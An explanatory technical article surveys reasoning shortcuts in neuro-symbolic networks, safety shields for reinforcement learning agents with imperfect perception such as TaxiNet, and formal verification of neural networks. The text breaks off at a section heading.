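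*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks can judge most Sudoku boards correctly while misreading most of the digits. In one task, networks trained on 300 four-by-four boards of handwritten digits, each labeled only "valid" or "invalid". Those trained with soft grounding, a method that searches among the digit assignments that fit each label and is guided by the network's predictions, judged 75.8 percent of new boards correctly but identified only 31.8 percent of the digits. Random guessing among four digits would get 25 percent right.

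Whether a board is valid depends only on which squares contain the same digit, so any consistent renaming of the four digits fits the labels. Only one of the 24 ways to assign the four names is correct.

In another of their tasks, the networks learned from the sums of digit pairs that were both even or both odd, and the test used pairs with one of each. The results for both tasks, averaged over ten training runs, were:

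| Method | Sudoku digits | Sudoku boards | Digits in sums | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | 31.8% | 75.8% | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Semantic loss with one labelled example per digit | 98.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| Soft grounding with one labelled example per digit | 98.6% | 89.8% | 96.4% | 93.0% |

A sum accuracy of 5.1 percent is worse than always answering "9", which would be right 20 percent of the time if all the mixed pairs are equally common. The second method did much better on average but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 points on the sums. Galván-López and colleagues attribute this variation to runs that ended in shortcuts. The same design, data and rule can therefore produce a sound network in one run and a faulty one in another.

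These puzzles use clean images, and shortcuts may be less common where concepts look very different from one another. The evidence from real driving images is less detailed but not encouraging. Of the ten remedies the survey lists, four have failed to prevent every shortcut on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, and nobody has tested the other six on it.

### The ambulance

A shortcut causes harm when someone uses the learned concepts for a new purpose. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues imagine an autonomous ambulance that reuses the car's network with an extra rule that lets it drive through a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road. If the network learned the merged or the swapped meaning, it outputs "red light, no pedestrian" when a pedestrian steps into the road. The new rule then permits the ambulance to go, and it drives at the pedestrian. This happens even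 though the rule is sensible, the logic applies it correctly, and the same network always led to correct decisions in the car.

This is a thought experiment, but engineers often reuse trained networks, and reusable concepts are one of the main advertised benefits of neuro-symbolic systems. The survey describes two related problems. If developers later teach the same network a rule about stop signs, its corrupted "red light" concept may come to include stop signs too. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light was red, which would mislead anyone investigating an incident.

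Marconato and colleagues also give the best argument that shortcuts can be harmless. Shortcuts don't change accuracy on the original task, and the outputs still satisfy the rule. Someone who only wants a car to stop and go at the right moments doesn't need the network to learn the right concepts.

The reply is correct only if "the original task" means the same rule and the same combinations of concepts. In the digit-sum test, the rule stayed the same but the pairings were new. If a car's training never included a pedestrian at a red light, some of the 35 shortcuts output "neither" in that situation, and the car drives on. A developer relying on this reply needs to know that training covered every combination the car will encounter, which is hard to check without concept labels.

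### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is to have people label the concepts in the training images. Suppose they label whether each frame contains a red light. In a frame with only a pedestrian, the network must then report no red light, so it must report a pedestrian for the rule to require stopping. In the two situations with a red light, it can report a pedestrian or not, so 2 × 2 = 4 remappings fit both the rule and the labels, and three of them are shortcuts. Labelling pedestrians as well rules out all three.

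But the labels also have to cover the combinations of concepts. If people label both concepts only in frames that contain at most one of them, the network can still report any of three combinations when both are present, which leaves two shortcuts. With 20 concepts, full coverage could require labelling up to a million combinations. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues called concept labels the only general and certain remedy, yet the survey lists them among the remedies that failed to prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Both statements can be true, because concept labels are certain to work only when they cover every combination and the network fits them all.

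Developers can also change the rule. For example, they can add that a light is never red and green at once, which stops the network from calling a pedestrian a red light in frames where it also detects a green one. This requires no labels, but it works only if such frames occur and someone thinks of the right addition. Some rules, such as the one for the sum of two digits, are already complete, so there is nothing to add.

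**Training on several tasks.** Adding a second task can teach a network to separate concepts that it confuses when trained on the first alone. Suppose the developers also have recordings of emergency drives, in which the driver stops if and only if there is a pedestrian. The network must now identify pedestrians correctly in every situation, and the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to three. With those three, the network misreports the red light only when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't change the output of either rule. This approach requires a second set of recordings, and emergency drives through red lights are not easy to collect.

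It is also hard to tell which tasks will help. In the example with 2, 3, 4 and 5, ruling out every shortcut requires asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger. The survey shows that asking for only the sum and the larger digit leaves a shortcut. It recommends the sum and the product instead and states that only the correct reading then fits, but these two tasks don't determine the order of the two digits. A network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

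Extracting each concept separately reduced the XOR case from 15 shortcuts to one without any labels. For the driving rule, no shortcut would remain if the red-light detector received only the part of the image with the traffic light and the pedestrian detector only the part with the road, because neither detector could respond to the other's object. But the image has to be divided first. In BDD-OIA this takes either hand-drawn boxes, which are seldom available, or another network that finds objects and makes its own errors. The remedy is also somewhat circular, since reliably finding the region with the pedestrian already involves much of the work of detecting one.

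*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) proposes labelling only a few examples of each concept and using them to build a prototype. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and a new image is assigned to the concept with the nearest prototype. The examples tie each name to a certain appearance, so the names are no longer interchangeable. If the images of each concept form well-separated clusters, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does.

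In the Sudoku results above, one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies of it, raised digit accuracy from 32 to about 99 percent. Even small error rates matter, because the rule applies to all 16 digits on a board. At 98.6 percent accuracy per digit, all 16 are right only about 80 percent of the time if the errors are independent. On a harder puzzle with coloured shapes, the methods given labelled examples got 90 to 91 percent of the concepts and 82 to 84 percent of the labels right.

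Images of pedestrians, however, may not form clusters as neat as those of handwritten digits. For example, a child behind a pushchair and a road worker in high-visibility clothing can look more like other things in the street than like each other. Prototypes are among the remedies that did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, and Galván-López and colleagues leave driving images to future work.

**Reporting the ambiguity.** When no remedy is practical, a network can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. But ordinary networks tend to be very confident about concepts they have learned wrongly, and the rule contributes to this. Suppose a network is undecided about a "stop" frame and assigns "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. If it treats them as independent, the probability of "neither" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. Training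 penalises this shortfall, which pushes the network to become certain of at least one of the two, whether or not it is the right one.

A method called bears avoids this by training several concept extractors to fit the labels while rewarding them for disagreeing about the concepts. For a frame with a pedestrian, one extractor may report a pedestrian and another a red light. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, but both concepts imply "stop", so the action remains certain. The extractors agree on a green light because no other concept plays the same role in the rule. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten extractors are enough in practice. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single, more expressive network, and its confidence matches its accuracy as well as or better than that of bears.

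These methods show developers which concepts are worth paying to label, although they do not remove shortcuts. Asking people to label only the concepts the methods rate as most uncertain works better than choosing concepts by an ordinary network's confidence. The methods would also have shown the ambulance's designers that "pedestrian" was not safe to reuse. How well they work depends on how varied the extractors are. If all the extractors learn the same shortcut, they agree and the concept wrongly looks reliable.

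### Labels from pretrained models

Vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned images, may let developers avoid the cost of human labels. A developer can ask such a model whether a frame shows a pedestrian and use the answer for training. There is good reason to expect this to work, because a model that has to match pictures to captions such as "a red car" and "a red ball" needs to keep colour and shape separate. Its training therefore already resembles concept labelling and training on many tasks at once.

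The tests that Marconato and colleagues cite are less favourable. Two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, found that these models can get some basic visual concepts wrong. Also in 2025, Stein and colleagues had language models produce both the concepts and a program to solve a task. The models sometimes produced symbols that matched nothing in the input and still reached high accuracy, much like a reasoning shortcut. These studies all used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rates are probably out of date.

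Even imperfect labels can help break the tie between the 27 remappings under the driving rule. Suppose a model labels the object correctly in 90 percent of the frames that contain either a pedestrian or a red light, and mistakes it for the other in the rest. The correct remapping then agrees with 90 percent of the labels and the swapped one with 10 percent, so training favours the correct one.

Systematic errors are worse, because the network learns them. If the model labels everyone who pushes a bicycle as a bicycle, so will the network. The driving rule helps catch some of these errors. If the human driver stopped but the labels show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, something must be wrong, and software can find such frames automatically. But it can't find frames in which the model labeled one reason to stop as another, and those are the errors that produce shortcuts.

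### When the network learns the rules too

So far the rule has been fixed. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of concepts and then computes the answer from those alone, usually with a simple formula that it also learns from data. People use such models because they can inspect the concepts behind each answer. But with no fixed rule to constrain the concepts, the concepts and the formula can both be wrong and still produce the right answer together. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

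One example is the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can learn to map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are the right answers for the three kinds of training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which isn't a possible answer.

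On a version of this task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the network learns the rule. They do not count renamed concepts, such as calling every 3 a 7, as a shortcut if the learned formula reverses the renaming, because a person could rename the concepts afterwards.

The usual remedies help less here. Even full concept labels can leave the learned formula wrong, because they identify the digits but don't specify how to combine them. In the example, a network could read every digit perfectly and still learn a formula that fails on the missing kind of pair. As with ordinary shortcuts, a theorem guarantees the right result when the count is zero, but in the experiments even several remedies together often failed to achieve this.

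Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested many researchers' assumption that a network with the right symbols will be able to combine them in new ways. They used synthetic visual puzzles with three kinds of change: new objects, new relations between objects, and longer chains of inference than in training. Networks trained to go directly from the image to the solution did well on familiar puzzles but much worse after each kind of change. A version of Logic Tensor Networks that learned to revise its answer step by step under the rules did much better on the changed puzzles.

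Their short paper describes this pattern without giving figures, and some of the failures could come from wrong concepts rather than poor reasoning. The first group of networks may not have had the right symbols despite their high accuracy on familiar puzzles, since a network with a reasoning shortcut would score just as well. The finding also matters less for a system such as DeepProbLog, which does not have to learn the inference.

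## Shields that allow for errors in perception

Engineers who use an imperfect sensor usually measure its errors and leave a margin for them. Some researchers treat a concept extractor the same way. They accept that the network will sometimes miss a pedestrian on the road, measure how often this happens, and include that error rate in the proof. The proof then gives a probability that the system stays safe.

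This approach requires a table of the network's errors, but no theory of how the network works and no proof about the network itself. Comparing the network's outputs with the truth also exposes reasoning shortcuts, such as calling every pedestrian a red light. Counting the errors requires labelled data that records what each image shows. The approach works only if the measured error rates still apply when the system is in use and the resulting guarantee is strong enough to be useful.

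### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

A shield is the component that applies the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying out actions and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Some of those actions are dangerous, so the shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. This guarantee of safety doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so it holds even when the agent is a neural network that nobody understands.

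One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

To compute the shield, software first translates these rules from temporal logic into an automaton. The automaton tracks whatever matters for the rules, such as how long the valve has held its setting, and enters an error state when the system breaks a rule. The software combines the automaton with a rough model of how the water level can change each second. The result is a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks any change the model permits and the system picks a valve setting. The software then looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever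 the environment does. One way to find it is to start with all the non-error states, delete those from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, and repeat until none are left to delete. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. With nothing flowing out, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres reaches 99 and a tank at 94 reaches the forbidden 100. The shield calculates the 93-litre limit, which is not written into the rules. A shield for a car would similarly calculate that the car must brake while a pedestrian is still farther away than the stopping distance.

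Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rules under such a shield, and that the shield interferes no more than necessary. Both results assume that the model is correct. If the real tank does something that the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the game counts this as a win for the system and the guarantee no longer applies. Both results also assume that the shield knows the true water level. At each step the shield looks up the actions permitted in the state it observes, and the proof applies only if the tank is really in that state. If a faulty gauge reads 80 when the level is 95, the shield uses the list for 80, which includes opening the valve.

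### Risk that adds up over time

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. On a road this would rule out almost any movement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. For every action, a program called a model checker computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve after taking it. The shield blocks an action if this risk is too large compared with that of the safest action available, and a parameter δ sets the limit. When δ is 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk, so the limit is 2 percent if the safest action has a risk of 1 percent, and 80 percent if it has a risk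 of 40 percent.

They tested this on the video game Pac-Man. On a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games the agent won from 4 to 84 percent. On a large board with four ghosts, the agent won none with or without the shield, which looked only ten steps ahead and could not keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent.

A relative limit always allows at least one action, but it doesn't cap the total risk, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They also prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which no shield can keep all agents within the limit without interfering with some that already respect it. For example, suppose the limit is 50 percent and chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action and a fatal one. An agent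 that would take the fatal action only on the left fails half the time, which is within the limit, while an agent that would take it on both branches always fails. When the shield observes the agent on the left, it cannot distinguish between the two, because they differ only in what they would have done on the right.

An absolute limit does cap the total. Suppose the shield allows an action only if its risk is at most r. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most

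1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

The chance of getting through a single step is at least 1 − r, and these chances multiply, so the chance of getting through n steps is at least (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. With r = 0.01 and n = 30, this is about 0.74, so the bound on failure is about 26 percent. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 30 steps in three seconds. Lowering the bound to 1 percent over the same 30 steps requires an r of about 0.0003.

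Many systems will fail much less often than the bound allows, since most moments on a road are far from the limit. But no general formula can give a tighter bound, because a two-state system described by Scarbro and colleagues fails exactly as often as this one allows. Computing the risk over a longer period doesn't improve the bound.

The theorem requires that the agent starts in a safe state, always knows its true state and never gets stuck. An agent is stuck when no action is within the limit. This can happen with absolute limits but not with relative ones. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which an agent shielded with an absolute limit is almost certain to get stuck.

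### A set of states in place of a single guess

Much of the work on shields with imperfect perception uses TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, as one of five ranges, and its heading, as one of three, which gives 15 states. The controller can steer straight, left or right. The system fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

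Suppose the aircraft is at the far right of the taxiway, but the network estimates that it is at the far left. A shield that relies on this estimate forbids a left turn and allows a right turn, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to replace the network's single reported state with a set of states. This technique works with any classifier, including a language model that judges text. It needs calibration images that have known true states and were not used in training. The developer records the probability the network gave to each image's true state, then picks a threshold that nearly all of these probabilities reach. With the 825 calibration images in their experiment and a target of 95 percent, at least 785 of the probabilities must reach the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the threshold.

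The set then includes the true state with a probability of at least 95 percent, however bad the network is, but a worse network produces larger sets. This guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Images drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

The conformal shield allows an action only if a shield with perfect perception would allow it in every state in the set. If the set contains both the far left and the far right, the shield forbids both turns. It may still allow going straight, although in the model wind or faulty steering changes one in ten of these commands into a turn. If going straight is also too risky, the aircraft has no permitted action. Fifteen states can form more than 32,000 sets, but the software needs to work out the permitted actions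 only for sets that occur. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) similarly reduces computation for known states by analysing only those that the agent could reach in the near future.

Scarbro and colleagues hoped to prove a modest guarantee that, with at least a target probability such as 95 percent, the risk of an action the shield allows is at most r. This risk is optimistic because it is calculated as if the agent makes no more perception errors and acts as safely as possible from then on. They left the proof to future work. Their calibration data come from an agent that moves at random without a shield. The shielded agent meets a different mix of states, so its images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

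The mix of images affects how often the set contains the true state. Suppose it does so for 99 percent of images from the middle of the taxiway and 79 percent of images from its edges. If a fifth of the calibration images come from the edges, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95, as intended. If the shielded aircraft spends half its time near the edges, the rate drops to 0.89, even though the network performs as well as before on each kind of image.

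A developer could collect new calibration images with the shielded agent. However, recalibrating changes the shield and therefore the agent's behaviour. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating both steps, but leave open whether this would lead to the guarantee.

### Counting errors for each true state

A later paper, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), avoids this problem by counting errors separately for each true state. For example, the share of far-right images that the network reports as far left doesn't depend on how often the aircraft is at the far right, so it stays the same when the aircraft's behaviour changes. The method assumes that the developers know exactly how the aircraft moves and have to estimate only the perception errors.

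A finite sample leaves each error rate uncertain. If the network misreads 5 of 100 images of a state, the Clopper–Pearson method, which the shield uses, gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.3 percent. If it misreads none of the 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. TaxiNet has 16 states, counting failure, and 16 possible outputs, which makes 256 rates. To be 95 percent confident that all 256 intervals are right, the simplest calculation allows each one only a 0.02 percent chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider.

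The shield also uses earlier outputs. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot observe the state directly. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and output. Because the error rates are given as intervals, the shield has to keep a set of beliefs that covers every combination of rates within those intervals.

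Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states, which for a car could be "clear" and "pedestrian ahead". Before the new image, the probability of a clear road is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network, a poor one, now reports a clear road. It does so with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the road is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if a pedestrian is there. The lowest probability of a clear road that fits these figures is

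(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is about 0.87. Driving on is safe only if the road is clear. The shield compares the lowest value with a threshold β, so it lets the car drive on if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would get 0.73 and let the car drive on in both cases.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield stores only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. These limits define a region that contains the exact set. Because the region is larger, the shield may block an action that the exact calculation would allow, but it never allows one that the exact calculation would block.

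The guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr<sub>D</sub>[ Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (β × γ)<sup>H</sup> ] ≥ λ

H is the number of steps. The threshold β is the lowest probability, at any step, that a shield with perfect perception would allow the chosen action. γ is the lowest probability that the system stays in its safe set for one more step after such an action. The developers compute the intervals from the labelled data D, and λ is the confidence that these intervals contain all the true error rates. With confidence λ, the developers obtain a shield that keeps the system safe for H steps with a probability of at least (β × γ)<sup>H</sup>. The theorem assumes that the system starts in the safe set and that the shield always leaves the system at least one action to choose.

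In the TaxiNet tests γ was 1, because the perfect-perception shield admitted only actions that could not leave the safe set. The whole allowance for risk was therefore left for perception errors. With β = 0.95 and H = 20, the guaranteed probability is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 0.358. Scarbro and Mangal report a significance level of 0.05 for their intervals. If that level applies to each interval separately, rather than to all 256 together, the simple calculation gives no positive λ for the shields they tested.

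### Failing and getting stuck

In 200 simulated runs of 20 steps with β = 0.95, the aircraft avoided failure in 66 percent of runs, well above the guaranteed 35.8 percent. But the 66 percent includes runs in which the aircraft got stuck, and only 39.5 percent of runs reached the end. The certificate was also a poor guide to choosing β. Lowering β to 0.90 reduces the guaranteed probability to 12.2 percent, yet the aircraft avoided failure more often, in 74.5 percent of runs. This difference may be due to chance.

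An older kind of shield for POMDPs doesn't use error rates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) track the set of states that are still possible given everything the agent has observed, called the belief support. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe whichever of these states the agent is in. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, a 2020 paper on computing such shields, stresses that the region the agent must stay in doesn't depend on the exact transition probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) makes the computation more manageable by limiting the size of the belief support.

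The drawback is that the shield gives a state with a probability of one in ten thousand as much weight as one with a probability of a half. Because of the confusions the network can make on TaxiNet, safety is not certain from any list of states. The winning region is therefore empty and the shield permits no action. In the tests, it blocked almost every run from the first step.

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on TaxiNet, using error rates from real taxiing data and setting each shield for the fewest failures:

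| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Single belief, without intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Support-based | 9% | 91% | 0% |

When an optimiser picked the most harmful error rates within the intervals, the interval shield failed in 27 percent of runs and got stuck in 34.5 percent. It is the safest of the shields that complete a useful share of runs, but the single-belief shield completed more at a slightly lower threshold, finishing 63 percent of runs and failing in 36 percent.

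For a comparison with the conformal shield, they used perception data from the simulated taxiway of the 2025 paper, so the next figures belong to a different network and don't compare with those above:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, without intervals | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Conformal, 99.5% target | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% target | 75% | 0% | 25% |

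At the higher target, the sets are so large that often no action suits all their states. At the lower target, the aircraft never got stuck, but it failed in three runs out of four. Frequent failures are not surprising, because if the set misses the true state 5 percent of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps is 64 percent. The conformal shield also ignores earlier images and treats every state in its set alike, which makes it more cautious than the available information requires.

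Whether getting stuck is better than failing depends on what the system can do next. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for a human. A car can usually brake, though not safely on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck system take another image, halt or alert an operator. They also note that developers can measure how often a system gets stuck before they deploy it, and use the result to improve the design. With a stuck rate of 85 percent, this network is not good enough to taxi an aircraft under this rule.

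*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them as other shields would, which can keep the agent from getting stuck. The shield multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, given the noisy sensor readings, and then rescales the results. Suppose a car would drive on with probability 0.7 and stop with probability 0.3, and the sensor's score for a pedestrian is 0.2. Driving on gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and stopping keeps its weight of 0.3, so after rescaling the car drives on with probability 0.65. Such smooth adjustments help an agent learn, but they give a pedestrian little protection. They also depend on the sensor's scores being accurate probabilities.

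Better perception largely removes the tradeoff between failing and getting stuck. Scarbro and Mangal also tested shields on balancing a pole on a cart, where the network's output nearly identifies the state. Every shield that could run on this task completed at least 97 percent of runs at its best setting, and none got stuck. In a grid with obstacles, where 50 states share only three outputs, the interval shield failed in 5.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 80.5 percent. Using earlier outputs helps in such cases, but no shield can recover information the sensor never provided.

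The interval shield also scales poorly. On TaxiNet it takes about 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. It was too slow to use on the pole task, which has 82 states, or on another task with 344. A street scene described by just 20 yes-or-no concepts would have about a million states.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift can come from the agent or from the network's errors. A new policy changes how often the agent meets each state, as in the taxiway calculation above. Fog changes how often the network misreads a given state, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. The shields differ in which of these changes their guarantees survive:

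| Shield | Changed policy | Changed error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | No, unless someone corrects for it | No |
| Interval | Yes | Only while every rate stays within its interval |
| Support-based | Yes | Yes, unless the network makes an error that the model treats as impossible |

These entries follow from the mathematics. The comparison of the conformal and interval shields involved no shift of either kind, so it doesn't show how much each would lose in practice.

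The interval shield's tolerance for changed error rates depends partly on sample size, because Clopper–Pearson intervals account for sampling error but not for changes in conditions such as fog or darkness. Suppose the network misreads a state 10 percent of the time at night. If the developers had found 5 errors in 100 daytime images, their interval would reach up to 11.3 percent and cover the night-time rate. If they had found 50 errors in 1,000 images, the interval would run from 3.7 to 6.5 percent and would not cover it. Collecting more daytime data therefore makes the shield less restrictive, but it also makes the guarantee more likely to fail when conditions change. Developers who want protection at night have to collect images at night or widen the intervals by an amount they choose themselves, since no formula gives it.

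The "yes" for a changed policy also depends on the state description including everything that affects the errors. For example, "pedestrian ahead" covers a pedestrian at 5 metres and one at 50. A faster car has to detect people from farther away, where the network misses more of them, so its error rate for "pedestrian ahead" rises with its speed. Developers can add distance to the state, but light, weather and clothing also affect the errors, and each addition multiplies the number of error rates to measure.

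*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends shielding to cases where developers do not know the world model's transition probabilities. The shield keeps the system within its risk limit even under the worst probabilities in a given set, and developers can estimate that set from samples. The method assumes that the agent knows its state, so it does not deal with perception errors. The interval shield handles those errors but not uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

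Repeated errors may be the hardest problem for this approach. In a POMDP, the chance of an error depends on the current state and not on whether the network just made the same error. Suppose a network misses 5 percent of pedestrians because one person in twenty wears clothing that it never recognises. Under the model, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8,000. The real probability is 1 in 20, because the network misses the same people every time. Each further report of a clear road raises the probability the shield assigns to the road being clear, although the report contains no new information. Scarbro and Mangal let the error rates vary from step to step within their intervals, but after the first miss the chance of another is 100 percent, far outside any interval around 5 percent. Some automatic braking systems had this kind of trouble with high-visibility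 clothing at night.

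## Proving that a network obeys a rule about learned concepts

A shield relies on measured error rates and needs no proof about the network itself. Neural network verification uses the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to try to prove that a rule holds for every input in a given region, including inputs nobody has tested. A policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, is called verified if it has such a proof. The method works best when the rule is about quantities the network receives as inputs.

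### Rules about distances and angles

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a large table of advice. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Under one rule, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. Every condition in this rule is a range for one of the inputs, so the rule needs no concept extractor. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved rules of this kind with a program called Reluplex.

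Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. The verifier writes every unit as an equation, adds the conditions on the inputs, and adds the condition that the output breaks the rule. A solver searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the rule. If no solution exists, the rule holds for every input in the ranges. The search is hard because each unit has two cases and an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which makes up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

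A faster method calculates with ranges of values instead of single values, so one calculation can cover infinitely many situations. Suppose a toy controller has one unit, h = max(0, 3v − d), where v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it brakes when h is above 5. The rule requires it to brake whenever v is between 10 and 15 metres per second and d is at most 20 metres. In that range, the smallest possible value of 3v − d is 3 × 10 − 20 = 10, so h is always above 5 and the controller obeys the rule.

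Ranges can also be too wide. If two units both output x and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if x lies between 0 and 1, the range method gives a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two units as independent. The network may therefore obey a rule that this method fails to prove.

### From numbers to pixels

With a camera, the inputs are pixel values, and no range of pixel values corresponds to a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They proposed specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object. This requirement works for collisions without mentioning the network or its concepts, but a rule about stop signs or school buses has to mention the concept, because what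 the car must do depends on what the object is.

Most verification of image networks has focused on robustness, which doesn't require a definition of a concept such as "pedestrian". A person labels one image x, and the verifier checks that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance ε of x. Because the result covers only images close to x, it can't establish that a car stops for pedestrians in general.

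### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to let another network define the concept. They call it a specification network. If f is the driving policy and g is a network trained only to detect stop signs, the rule "decelerate at stop signs" becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate". In their specification language, NESAL, it has three parts:

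{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first line requires both networks to receive the same image, the second runs them, and the third states what must be true of their outputs. A rule can include several specification networks or use one network more than once.

The proof step is the same as for ACAS Xu, except that the solver receives the equations of both networks. It searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "decelerate". Xie and colleagues built this on an existing verifier, Marabou, without substantially changing its core.

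They tested it on networks that classified images of handwritten digits or ten kinds of German traffic sign, rather than on networks that drive a car. The first rule was that if the specification network detects a certain digit or sign, the main network must give the same answer. For the signs, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, the main network had three hidden layers of 12 units, and the specification network had three of 5. Marabou proved this rule in all 50 tasks with signs, which covered ten signs and five sets of networks. The other 2,150 tasks included the same rule for digits and two further rules for both datasets. One of these tasks ran out of time, and all the others produced counterexamples. The low success rate is little evidence of how well the method works, since nobody had trained the networks to obey the rules.

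The 50 successes also call for some caution. The rule had no condition on the input, so it covered every possible grid of numbers, including pure noise, and it is surprising that two separately trained networks would agree completely on all of these. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution explains the agreement. It is also possible that some specification networks never output "yes", in which case the rule holds trivially. A solver could check this by searching for an input that makes g output "yes", but the paper doesn't describe such a check.

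Noise also makes many counterexamples useless. When Xie and colleagues checked whether a digit network was confident in its answers on every input, the counterexamples looked like random dots. They then used another network, an autoencoder, to define a second concept, an ordinary image. An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it, usually badly if the image is unlike its training data. Limiting the rule to images that the autoencoder reconstructed well produced counterexamples that looked much more like digits.

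### What agreement between two networks proves

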